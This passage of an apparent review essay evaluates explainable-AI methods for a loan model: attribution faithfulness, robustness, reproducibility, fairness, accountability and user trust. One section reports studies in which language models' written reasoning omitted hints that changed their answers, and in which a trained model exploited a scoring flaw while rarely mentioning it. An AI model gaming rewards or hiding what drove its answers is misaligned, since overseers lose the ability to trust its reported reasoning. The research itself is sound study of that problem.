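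For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test examples. They used the contributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. They checked the predictions by changing the feature and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour close to the example, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

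Their remedy is to test the model directly. If the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, the lender can enter a higher income and see what happens, as it would to produce a counterfactual explanation. This takes more computing when there are many features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect most cases where a model responds to any of ten features, provided that its output never changes too steeply.

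So an attribution can be formally complete but not complete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, because it may not help anyone anticipate what the model will do. SHAP's numbers correctly divide the gap between the applicant and the average, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of what would happen if the applicant changed something.

### A ratio for robustness

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They measure this with a local Lipschitz ratio, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input:

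‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the original input, x′ is a nearby one, φ gives the list of contributions, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. The tester searches the neighbourhood of x for the x′ that gives the largest ratio.

Suppose the lender puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1, and a change of 0.01 in the applicant's inputs changes the attribution from (−0.20, −0.15, +0.05) to (−0.05, −0.30, +0.05). Income's contribution rises by 0.15, debt's falls by 0.15 and length of employment's stays the same.

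- Change in the explanation: √(0.15² + 0.15² + 0²) ≈ 0.212
- Change in the input: 0.01
- Ratio: 0.212 / 0.01 ≈ 21

The new contributions still add up to −0.30, so the completeness check can't detect the problem. But the applicant who first heard that the main reason was income would now hear that it was debt.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no value of the ratio is ideal for every purpose, and use it only to compare methods. A simple model still gives some sense of scale. If the loan score were a weighted sum of the three features, no weight could be larger than 1, because the score stays between 0 and 1. SHAP's ratio could not exceed the largest weight, so it couldn't exceed 1 either. A ratio of 21 means much less regular behaviour than that.

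The irregularity may be in the model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a limit on how much less stable exact SHAP contributions can be than the model they explain. In the simplest version, if the model's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, the contributions never change by more than 2√d × L times that change, where d is the number of features. With three features, 2√3 is about 3.5, so a ratio of 21 requires L to be at least 6. This means that a change of 0.01 in the input can move the score by about 0.06 somewhere nearby.

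SHAP's explanation can change even when the applicant's own score doesn't, because SHAP also runs the model on mixtures, such as this applicant's income combined with somebody else's debt, and the model may be unstable there. An unstable explanation can therefore be a warning about the model. Sampling errors can also make the contributions unstable, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

A low ratio isn't enough to make an explanation good. A program that gave income as the reason for every refusal, in the same words each time, would have a ratio of zero. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanation methods on transparent models, where explanations can be compared with the right answer. It found that LIME appeared to be the least robust method but gave the most accurate explanations by two of the paper's measures.

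### The first fragility tests

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou took 512 photographs that a neural network had classified correctly and shifted every pixel's value slightly up or down at random. The network's labels did not change. For each of three explanation methods, they then compared the 1,000 pixels ranked as most important before and after the shift. On average, fewer than 30% were the same.

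Deliberate changes distorted the explanations more. The researchers altered the pixels in a photograph of a truck so that the explanation highlighted a cloud above the truck, while the network still recognised the truck. They also tested explanations that list the training images that most influenced a decision. After a small deliberate change, only two of the top five images remained in the top five on average.

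The 30% figure somewhat exaggerates the effect of random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues note in an appendix that noise mostly left the overall shape of the highlighted areas intact, so a person might not have noticed much difference. They also deny that their results show the explanation methods are broken. The methods they tested on pixels measure how sensitive the network is at a particular image, and they may do this correctly for both the original and the altered image. The explanations would then differ because the network's sensitivity varies sharply from one image to the next.

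Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found similar problems a year later, using their ratio. LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations for a simple linear classifier but very different ones for neighbouring inputs to a neural network. The researchers also tested seven methods on a network that reads handwritten digits. Small changes to the input affected the explanations from all seven, and LIME's most. A barely visible change to a photograph of a dog moved a network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the explanation looked remarkably different.

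They weren't sure that explanations should always be more stable than this. A developer looking for bugs wants to know about every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to learn about the subject itself, such as which symptoms indicate a disease, would do better with an explanation that leaves out the erratic ones. The lender's developers and its loan officers might therefore reasonably want different degrees of robustness.

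### Robustness tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests still find LIME and SHAP unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found that both had much lower average robustness scores than DeepLIFT, which traces an output back through a neural network. The paper's method for combining explanations excludes LIME and SHAP because their instability might spoil the result.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands, as companies routinely do. Patel trained a model on American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed while replacing each person's age with a single representative age for their band. Patel tried two kinds of bands, with three, five or ten bands of each kind, and used the same 120 people in all six conditions.

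LIME and SHAP both use random sampling, so their results vary a little even when nothing has changed. Patel measured this variation first and then checked whether the age bands had a larger effect:

| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions where age's contribution changed by more than the method's own random variation | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Consistency when repeated on unchanged inputs | Higher | 2.5 to 4.6 times lower |

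LIME seems less affected by the age bands partly because its random variation is large enough to hide their effect. Without this control, noise could easily have looked like an effect.

The predictions were fairly stable, with the predicted class changing for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, depending on the condition. But for 45% to 94% of people, SHAP's contribution for age changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same. A loan officer who looked only at the main reasons for a score, without comparing the numbers, would probably not notice the change in age's contribution.

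The experiment doesn't show that the changes in the SHAP values were errors. With three bands of equal width, the model treated everyone younger than about 41 as if they were 29, so the explanation for a 40-year-old should arguably change even if the prediction doesn't. Patel acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the bands on the explanation from their effect on what the model receives. The experiment also covers only one model and one feature.

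Nobody has solved the problem in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) suggests future research on certifying that a slight change in the input will change an attribution by no more than a set amount. It also reports that benchmarks for explanations often give conflicting results, so a method that does well on one may do badly on another.

### Running the same explanation twice

The simplest test of reproducibility is to explain the same decision twice. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design, because it generates a new set of altered copies of the input every time. SHAP has a similar problem when there are too many features to try every combination. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so programs usually try a random sample.

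Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explanation method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets to see how far down the ranking of features the order stayed reliable. Suppose that over 50 runs, income's contribution stays between −0.18 and −0.22, and debt's stays between −0.13 and −0.17. The ranges don't overlap, so the lender can safely say that income mattered more. If they overlapped heavily, the order would depend on which run the lender used.

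SHAP did better than LIME overall. SHAP's results were practically identical every time on two of the datasets, while SHAP and LIME were closer on a heart disease dataset. DiCE, which produces counterfactual explanations, did worse than both, and on one dataset it came close to a baseline that assigned importance at random.

Random sampling is probably the easiest source of instability to deal with, because a lender can take more samples or average several runs. It could also store the random seed, the number that determines which samples the program draws, and get the same explanation every time. That would make the explanation reproducible in a narrow sense, but it would only hide the instability, since debt might have come first with another seed.

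### Retraining the same model

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and the explanations can change even when the model gets no better or worse. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes this problem in cancer research, where models that classify patients equally accurately can rank different genes as most important.

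Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when features are strongly related and about equally useful:

- **Faithful:** it matches the order of importance in the model.
- **Stable:** it stays the same after retraining.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This is a third meaning of the word, unrelated to accuracy or to contributions that add up.

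For the proof, suppose salary and bonus carry nearly the same information about borrowers. Training could produce one good model that relies more on salary and another that relies more on bonus. A faithful ranking would put salary first for one model and bonus first for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both must therefore be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie.

To see how common this is, they trained 20 models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of related features swapped places in more than 10% of the models. They also looked at several sets of credit data:

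| Data | Result of retraining |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated loan applications, with five related kinds of income | 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants had a different main reason for refusal depending on the model |
| Simulated credit records | Income and debt-to-income ratio swapped places in 8% of models |
| German Credit, 1,000 records | Type of job and owning a telephone swapped places in 40% of models |
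| Lending Club, 32,581 loans | No unstable pairs |

These results are much more varied than the paper's summary suggests when it describes the ranking of related features as a coin toss. In the simulated records, income and debt-to-income ratio swapped places in only 8% of models, although the introduction says each could come first about half the time. The features in the Lending Club data were also related, but their order held because some were clearly more important than others. The most common swap in the simulated applications was between salary and bonus, which makes little difference to an applicant who needs to earn more either way.

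Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their attributions, and reporting a tie when two features are too close to separate. In the simulated applications, this gave every refused applicant a stable main reason. But if the lender uses only one of the 25 models to make decisions, the average mostly reflects the 24 other models, which played no part in the refusal. The lender could avoid this by basing its decisions on the average of the models' scores.

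*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises the deeper problem that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member" of a set of equally good models. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant who asks why a lender refused them needs an explanation of the model the lender used, even if it could have used many others. A scientist who wants to know which genes cause a disease has much more reason to worry, because the answer shouldn't depend on a random seed.

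Different attributions also don't prove that two models work differently inside. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares attributions for models that make the same prediction about the same case. It treats disagreement between the attributions as evidence that the models rely on different features, but not as proof that they use different mechanisms.

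### When explanation methods disagree

A lender could try to check an attribution against one from another method. In *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed. Sometimes they disagree because they measure different things. In the form that Patel used, SHAP calculates a feature's contribution by comparing the person with a reference group, while LIME estimates a slope, which is how much the output would change if the feature changed a little. For the loan applicant's low income, a SHAP contribution of −0.20 and a positive LIME slope could both be correct.

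Schuster and Boge think the underlying difficulty is that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with. They propose looking for consistency instead, and set two requirements:

| Requirement | What the tester compares | When the explanation or method passes |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory robustness | Different methods with the same goal | They agree about the same decision or model, and differ when the decisions or models are clearly different |
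| Explanation method robustness | One method with itself | It explains similar decisions or models similarly, and clearly different ones differently |

Every method should pass the second test before anyone compares it with others. The lender would first check that SHAP and LIME each behave sensibly across many applicants, then see whether they agree about this applicant.

The reasoning, taken from ordinary science, is that if several methods with different weaknesses reach the same result, a weakness of any one method is less likely to have produced it. But the methods may agree for a bad reason. Schuster and Boge discuss an experiment on saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image. Many of the maps looked strikingly similar whether the network was trained or had random parameters and had learned nothing. Two such maps could match perfectly because both pick out the outlines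 of objects in a photograph, yet reveal nothing about what the network had learned.

This is why both requirements cover differences as well as similarities. A program that always gives income as the reason would pass a test of similarity, but it would fail when tested on an applicant whose score depended mostly on debt. The Lipschitz ratio tests only for similarity.

Agreement between LIME and SHAP is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both run the model on artificial inputs that may resemble no real person. A model that behaves unusually on those inputs can make both methods give misleading explanations, and developers can exploit this to hide a model's bias.

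The two requirements are sensible but hard to apply. Someone has to decide how similar two explanations must be, and Schuster and Boge leave this to the context. It is also unclear when two models count as similar. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing mainly the models' outputs, but two loan models with nearly the same outputs could rely on different features, as in the salary and bonus example. A faithful method should then explain them differently, and a strict tester would wrongly fail it for doing so.

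Schuster and Boge say that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and that researchers still need to find out whether explanations that pass their tests are more often correct. They also argue that deep learning can be trustworthy only if explanation methods are robust, because trustworthy systems need explanations. Anyone who thinks a good track record can replace an explanation would reject that premise.

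### Testing a language model's written reasoning

With language models, researchers can partly make up for the lack of a correct explanation by introducing a cause themselves. They add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the model's answer, and see whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. Biases like this one lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks. The models almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answers.

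In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

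The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

These tests are better than most tests of attributions because the researchers know one thing that influenced the answer, but they only check whether the model reports that one thing. A model may leave out a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately, or mention every hint and leave out some other influence. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models. The results still give the loan applicant a good reason not to accept a fluent rationale as evidence of why the model refused the loan.

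### Consequences for the four-part proposal

The tests of completeness suggest that completeness makes a model more explainable only if completeness means accuracy. A lender that checked only whether the contributions added up could wrongly believe it had made its model more explainable.

Paterakis and colleagues define stability as robustness and reproducibility together, so the links from these two properties to stability need no evidence. The tests can measure how stable a particular system is. The lender should report at least two stability results, one for the model's scores and one for their explanations, because in Patel's work the predictions mostly held steady while many of the attributions changed.

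The tests also show that two of the four dimensions, stability and explainability, can conflict. An explanation that stays the same after retraining may have to be less faithful to the model in use, or rank fewer features. The proposal's diagram can't show this conflict either.

None of these tests involved users, so they provide no evidence about the last step, from the four dimensions to users' trust. An applicant who sees only one explanation won't know that a second run would have given a different one, and may trust an unstable explanation as much as a stable one.

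## Audits, interviews and field studies of responsibility and human-centred design

Computer tests can measure how stable a loan model and its explanations are, but not whether the lender is responsible or whether its software suits the people who use it. Researchers have mostly studied responsibility and human-centredness, two dimensions of the four-part proposal, through audits, document studies, interviews and small user studies. Paterakis and colleagues hold that responsibility requires fairness and increases with accountability, and that human-centredness increases with holisticness (explaining the whole process) and interactivity.

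### Whether explanations reveal unfairness

People who write principles for AI usually mention explanation and fairness together. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. Baker and Xiang go further and claim that explainability underlies every part of responsible AI. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and found seven claims about what XAI does:

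- It helps achieve fairness, in no particular sense.
- It helps people report whether a model meets a formal definition of fairness.
- It helps them find the sources of unfairness.
- It helps them reduce unfairness.
- It helps people judge for themselves whether a system is fair.
- It makes people see a system as fairer.
- It lets people apply their own ideas of fairness to decisions.

The first claim is too vague to test. Some articles go further and call XAI necessary or even sufficient for fairness, but Deck and colleagues reject both versions. An auditor can often detect unfair outcomes just by counting decisions, and people can understand a model perfectly and still find it unfair.

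The formal definitions also conflict. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants from one ethnic group would repay a loan, but only 60 of 100 from another, and that a model approves exactly those who would repay. The model satisfies "equal opportunity", which requires equal approval rates among qualified applicants, but violates "demographic parity", which requires equal approval rates overall. To satisfy both, the lender would have to refuse everyone or approve some people who would not repay, for example 20 from the second group. The lender can't determine from an attribution which definition to adopt. The four-part proposal doesn't help either, because it requires only unbiased predictions that favour no population, and people could interpret that as either definition.

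Many of the articles judge fairness by whether a model uses a sensitive feature such as race. Deck and colleagues object that a low contribution from that feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment of groups. A loan model that does not use ethnicity can still disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes. Using a sensitive feature can also make a model fairer. For example, richer students can afford to retake college entrance tests, so the same score may predict different results for different groups. A model given each student's group can adjust for this.

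Explanations are probably more useful for finding out why outcomes differ between groups, but *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi and Drobina, 2021) found that many prominent XAI tools lacked features that could be critical for detecting bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found signs in a small human study that people and its automatic method interpreted the same explanations of hate-speech detectors differently.

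### Innocent-looking explanations

A biased model can come with an explanation that makes it look fair. Deck and colleagues cite several studies that demonstrate this for popular post-hoc methods. They also cite a formal result that a person who sees one explanation of their own case can't detect the deception. The loan applicant who scored 0.20 could read the attribution and still be unable to tell that ethnicity affected the score.

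Companies may have a reason to prefer such explanations even if nobody intends to deceive. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by Jean-Marie John-Mathews which showed that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation that reveals the least about unfair incidents, because it attracts the least negative feedback. A regulator should therefore check the lender's decisions directly and not accept a reassuring explanation as proof of fairness.

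Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They imagine two applicants who are identical except for their ethnic group. Both get loans, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. A count of approvals would miss the difference. They would require that

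P(E | x, a) = P(E | x, b)

Here E is the explanation, x stands for the features relevant to the task, and a and b are two groups. In words, people with the same relevant features should be equally likely to get any given explanation, whatever their group.

The result of a fairness audit depends much on which features count as relevant. A model that penalises certain postcodes can pass if postcode counts as relevant, but may fail if it doesn't. Popoola and Sheppard argue that data alone can't settle whether explanations are fair, because the answer depends on assumptions about cause and effect, such as whether ethnicity influences where people live. This is a good argument against certifying fairness from explanations alone. Auditors can still use explanations to find particular problems, since one clearly unfair pattern is enough for that.

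Explanations can also be worse for some groups than for others. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini (2025) tested attribution methods on five language models and three tasks. The explanations' faithfulness, robustness and complexity differed by gender, even when the training data were particularly unbiased. If a lender's explanations had the same problem, women might receive less accurate reasons for refusal than men and find it harder to contest a mistake.

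### Whether fairness explanations make decisions fairer

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without expert training to decide from profiles whether to grant parole. The profiles came from COMPAS data, which the researchers altered so that each criminal history appeared with every combination of race and sex. Participants worked alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias.

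Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions, but the average gap between their accuracy for one group and for the other was smallest when they had the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

The gaps are hard to compare because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Even an unbiased person will rarely be equally accurate about four men and four women, and chance produces smaller gaps when there are more decisions. The last row below is a rough calculation of the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

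| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap by sex, in percentage points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap by race, in percentage points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

Chance alone could therefore explain the whole pattern. Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation before the study and found that the unequal numbers made no significant difference. Even so, someone should repeat the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition before anyone relies on the result.

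The AI was also simulated. The researchers set its recommendations to be right half the time and generated the charts from random numbers. The study could therefore show at most that a warning about bias makes people more careful, not that an explanation of a real model helps them recognise unfair advice.

Making people feel that a system is fair is easier, but less useful. One study that Deck and colleagues discuss found that perceived fairness depended mainly on whether the decision was favourable, and that people tended to regard negative decisions as unfair whatever the explanation. In another, explanations raised perceived fairness even when the researchers had presented the system as unfair. Deck and colleagues recommend aiming instead for people to see a system as fair only if it is.

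### What accountability needs besides an explanation

Cech's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), adapts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences, so an explanation is only one part of accountability.

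Suppose the refused applicant believes that the lender broke its own rule against penalising parental leave. The applicant needs at least three things besides the attribution:

- **Records.** The lender must have kept the application, the version of the model that scored it, and a note of what the loan officer did. Lenders retrain their models, so an explanation that they produce six months later may describe a different model.
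- **A responsible person.** Otherwise the officer can blame the software, and the software company can blame the bank's data.
- **A route of appeal.** Somebody must have the power to reverse the refusal. An accurate explanation of a wrongful refusal doesn't get the applicant a loan.

Deck and colleagues make a similar point about appeals. They cite a theory from organisational psychology that lists six components of a fair procedure, including the ability to correct its mistakes. Explanations might help people notice a mistake, but people also need a way to correct it, such as an appeal process.

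Naming a responsible person isn't enough. Deck and colleagues warn of "humans-in-the-loophole", people whose presence makes a decision look legitimate even though they only approve whatever the model recommends. A loan officer with two minutes for each application and no authority to overrule the score would fit that description.

Cech's main example from government is AMAS, a system that Austria's public employment service used to profile job seekers by their chances on the labour market. Cech and four colleagues analysed more than 134 internal and public documents about it. They found problems of bias and discrimination, a lack of transparency about how the system worked as a whole, and no way to explain individual results afterwards. In the acknowledgements, Cech thanks colleagues for fighting "bureaucratic and political hurdles" to get access to the case.

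AMAS had plenty of documentation, but this didn't make it accountable. A job seeker who can't find out how the system reached a result has little to base an appeal on, even if a formal appeals process exists. If outside researchers struggled to get access, an unemployed person acting alone would probably find it even harder.

Cech found similar problems in EnerCoach, an energy accounting system whose calculations are presumably much simpler than a neural network's. Cech interviewed people involved with the system and reviewed its code, and stakeholders then helped design improvements. These problems suggest that a system can lack accountability for reasons unrelated to black-box models, and that better XAI methods alone wouldn't solve the problem. In *Beyond Transparency* (2020), Cech had already questioned whether transparency alone could deliver accountability.

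Accountability is therefore partly a property of institutions. Two banks could use the same loan model with the same explanations, but only one might keep proper records and hear appeals. The four-part proposal can allow for this if "system" includes the bank, but a software company couldn't guarantee the bank's accountability.

### What users ask for

A human-centred system has to fit its users' needs, and interviews are the obvious way to learn about them. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Vera Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. They started with a list of questions that existing XAI methods can answer and used the interviews to extend it. The resulting question bank includes why the system gave this result, why it didn't give another, what would happen if an input changed, what data it learned from, and how often it makes mistakes.

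The question bank shows that users want to know about more than a model's individual outputs. But Liao and colleagues interviewed people who design products for users, so the questions are partly what designers believe users ask.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings, for *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023). They showed participants mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. Participants generally cared more about information that would help them work with the app than about its technical details. They wanted to know when to trust an identification, how to take better photographs and how to recognise birds themselves. They preferred explanations that pointed to parts of the bird, as a birdwatcher might.

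These users wanted more than trust from an explanation. Someone who learns to photograph a bird from the side gets better results from the same model, whether or not they trust it more. A loan applicant might care more about which documents to bring next time than about how the model works.

Professionals can have different needs from casual users. Paterakis and colleagues describe a study in which 14 domain experts examined explanations for medical diagnosis. The experts wanted help generating alternative diagnoses, access to the raw data, and several detailed explanations instead of one shallow one. These requests make sense for a doctor who has to defend a diagnosis, but most birdwatchers would find that much information excessive.

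In another set of interviews, by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), non-experts in machine learning were unhappy with fixed explanations and wanted to ask questions in ordinary language. According to Paterakis and colleagues, the interviewees also wanted explanations for particular subgroups of the data and a way to know whether an explanation was correct. Correctness is hard to check because researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with.

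Small interview studies like these are good at discovering needs but bad at measuring how common those needs are. If one user in ten has a certain need, interviews with 20 randomly chosen users have about an 88% chance of including at least one such person. But if 10 of the 20 want something, the true share among all users could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Both figures assume a random sample, and volunteers are rarely a random sample. People who agree to spend an hour talking about a bird app probably like birds, or the app, more than most users do.

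Studies often report too little about their participants for readers to tell who was left out. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) covers 164 papers. Of the 103 that gave some information about participants, 59 reported gender, 10 reported ethnicity and only 3 reported income. This matters for lending because people refused loans by a model may differ in gender, ethnicity or income from people who volunteer for studies.

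### Does explaining the whole process help?

Holisticness should make a system more human-centred if users want and can use an explanation of the whole process. The evidence is mixed, and the best-known studies are small.

Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013) studied 17 non-experts as they learned about a recommendation system. Paterakis and colleagues report that understanding the whole prediction process helped participants understand the model better. This supports the link only for part of what the proposal means by "holistic". The prediction process runs from a person's data to a recommendation, but the proposal also covers how developers collected the data, set up the analysis and checked the model's quality. The finding also doesn't show that participants trusted the system for good reasons or made better choices.

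Marc-André Zöller and colleagues (2023) come closer to the proposal's idea, because their study of automated machine learning included explanations of the learning process. Their 36 participants had varied expertise:

| | Domain experts | Machine-learning experts |
|---|---|---|
| What they concentrated on | A simpler model that approximates the whole black box | The sequence of processing steps and the intermediate results |
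| Whether explanations of the learning process helped | No | Yes |

The participants generally preferred too many explanations to too few, and liked visual ones. But domain experts didn't benefit from explanations of the learning process, which is one of the six parts to be explained under the proposal. A more holistic explanation is therefore not always more human-centred, because leaving out the learning process takes better account of some users' expertise.

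Paterakis and colleagues could answer that their agent would give each user only the relevant parts of the explanation. That is sensible, but the benefit would then come from selecting information well, and the complete explanation would matter mainly because it gives the agent more to select from. For example, a loan officer may never ask how the developers chose the training data, yet need to know when an unusual applicant appears.

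Longer explanations also have drawbacks. Paterakis and colleagues cite a study of 100 people in which larger explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied. In another study, of 70 people, those who received more relevant information spent longer on the task but did no better. The information became useful only after people had used the system several times. An officer who reviews applications every day might use the system often enough to benefit, but an applicant who sees only one explanation would not.

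### Interactivity, preference and better decisions

The interviews by Lakkaraju and colleagues are evidence that people want to talk to a system. Three of those researchers, Lakkaraju, Dylan Slack and Sameer Singh, also helped build TalkToModel, a program that lets people question a model in ordinary language. In a 2023 study on disease prediction by Slack and colleagues, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over a point-and-click dashboard, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use.

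These are preferences, but Slack and colleagues also asked participants questions about the model, such as which features mattered most. Participants answered more of them correctly with TalkToModel than with the dashboard. This is better evidence because it shows that conversation can help people find out what a model does. However, people who understand a model can still make the wrong decision about a patient. For example, a doctor could quickly learn that a model relies on blood pressure and still follow a wrong prediction.

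Interactivity is fairly strongly linked to human-centredness, if that means fitting the user's needs. A person who can ask questions can choose the topic and the level of detail, so the designers don't have to guess. The link is weaker for people who don't know what to ask. The refused applicant might ask about income and debt but never think to ask whether the model was trained on data from many self-employed people. Good software would mention this without being asked, which is closer to giving advice than to answering questions.

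Whether interactivity leads to appropriate reliance is a question for controlled trials, since people often like tools that don't improve their decisions.

### Who built the tool

A study in Vienna suggests that users may base their trust in a tool on who built it rather than on its explanations. For *eRollin' On Green*, Cech and Wagner (2019) worked with residents of the Aspern Seestadt district on a digital tool that showed people their individual carbon footprints. The tool explained its data sources, calculations and possible limitations. According to Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, participants appreciated this information, but it didn't noticeably change their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted the tool largely because they believed it was built by researchers and not by a company seeking profit.

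This trust may be rational, since a company that sells electric scooters has a reason to make them look green, whereas a university team has less to gain from a flattering number. But well-meaning researchers can also miscalculate. If participants would have trusted an inaccurate version just as much, then by Jacovi and Miller's test their trust was not warranted, because the tool's accuracy didn't cause it.

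Other studies of similar tools found more interest in explanations. Meurer, Lawo and colleagues (2019) interviewed 14 people who had used tools that give feedback on their environmental impact. The interviews pointed to a need for better information on how such tools measure sustainable travel, and for more opportunities to help shape them. *EnRoute* (2026) describes three versions of an app for lower-carbon shopping and travel. A short tutorial and explanations inside the app were associated with greater clarity, trust and engagement with the app's sustainability score.

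The results are compatible, since people can want to know how a tool calculates a score even if the answer doesn't change how much they trust it. The Vienna residents also had a reason to trust the tool before they read any explanation, which users of an unfamiliar app may lack. A lender probably starts with less trust than either, because applicants know that it profits from its decisions.

None of the three studies is strong evidence about AI in general. The Vienna tool calculated carbon footprints, and Atf and Lewis don't mention a machine-learning model in it. The researchers recruited *EnRoute*'s users through social media, sustainability forums, personal networks and community partnerships, so the users probably cared more about the environment than most people. Random assignment to different tutorial conditions makes comparisons between those groups fairer. But everyone had the app,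 so the study can't show what effect the app had.

*EnRoute* also shows the problem with asking people what they would do. Its first version was a survey of intentions, in which people showed strong interest in sustainable shopping but were much less willing to change how they travel, most often because of limited public transport. A survey that asked only whether they cared about sustainability would have missed this. Similarly, most of a bank's customers would probably say they want explanations if asked. To learn whether explanations affect their trust, the bank would have to give different customers different explanations and compare the results.

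## Experiments on what explanations do to trust and reliance

Researchers have run many controlled experiments on explanations and trust, mostly online and with paid participants instead of real customers or loan officers. In most of them, explanations changed how much people trusted or followed an AI system more easily than how well they made decisions.

### What the experiments measure

In a typical experiment, people make a series of decisions with advice from an AI system, and the researchers randomly choose who also sees explanations. Because the assignment is random, differences between the groups are probably due to the explanations. The researchers may record how much people say they trust the system, how often their final decisions agree with its advice, and how often those decisions are right.

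An explanation can change one of these without changing the others. Suppose a loan officer decides on 100 applications with a model that is right about 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| All recommendations followed | 76 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

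Without explanations, the officer makes 68 correct decisions by following right recommendations and 12 by rejecting wrong ones. With explanations, the numbers are 72 and 8. The officer relies on the model more, but gains four correct decisions and loses four, so accuracy stays the same. A researcher would need to measure both agreement and accuracy to find that explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy.

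When there are only two options, such as lending or refusing, the general rule is

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, r is how often the person follows right ones, and w is how often the person follows wrong ones. In the example, p is 0.8, r rises from 0.85 to 0.90, and w rises from 0.40 to 0.60. If the model were right 95% of the time and r and w changed by the same amounts, accuracy would rise from about 84% to 87.5%. The explanations would seem to have helped, even though the officer had become worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

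*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies with this problem, including one on loan defaults. In all eight, the AI was better than the people it advised. In one of them, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time, while people with the AI's help managed 75%. They would have done best by always following the AI, so anything that made them follow it more would have helped.

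### Early experiments

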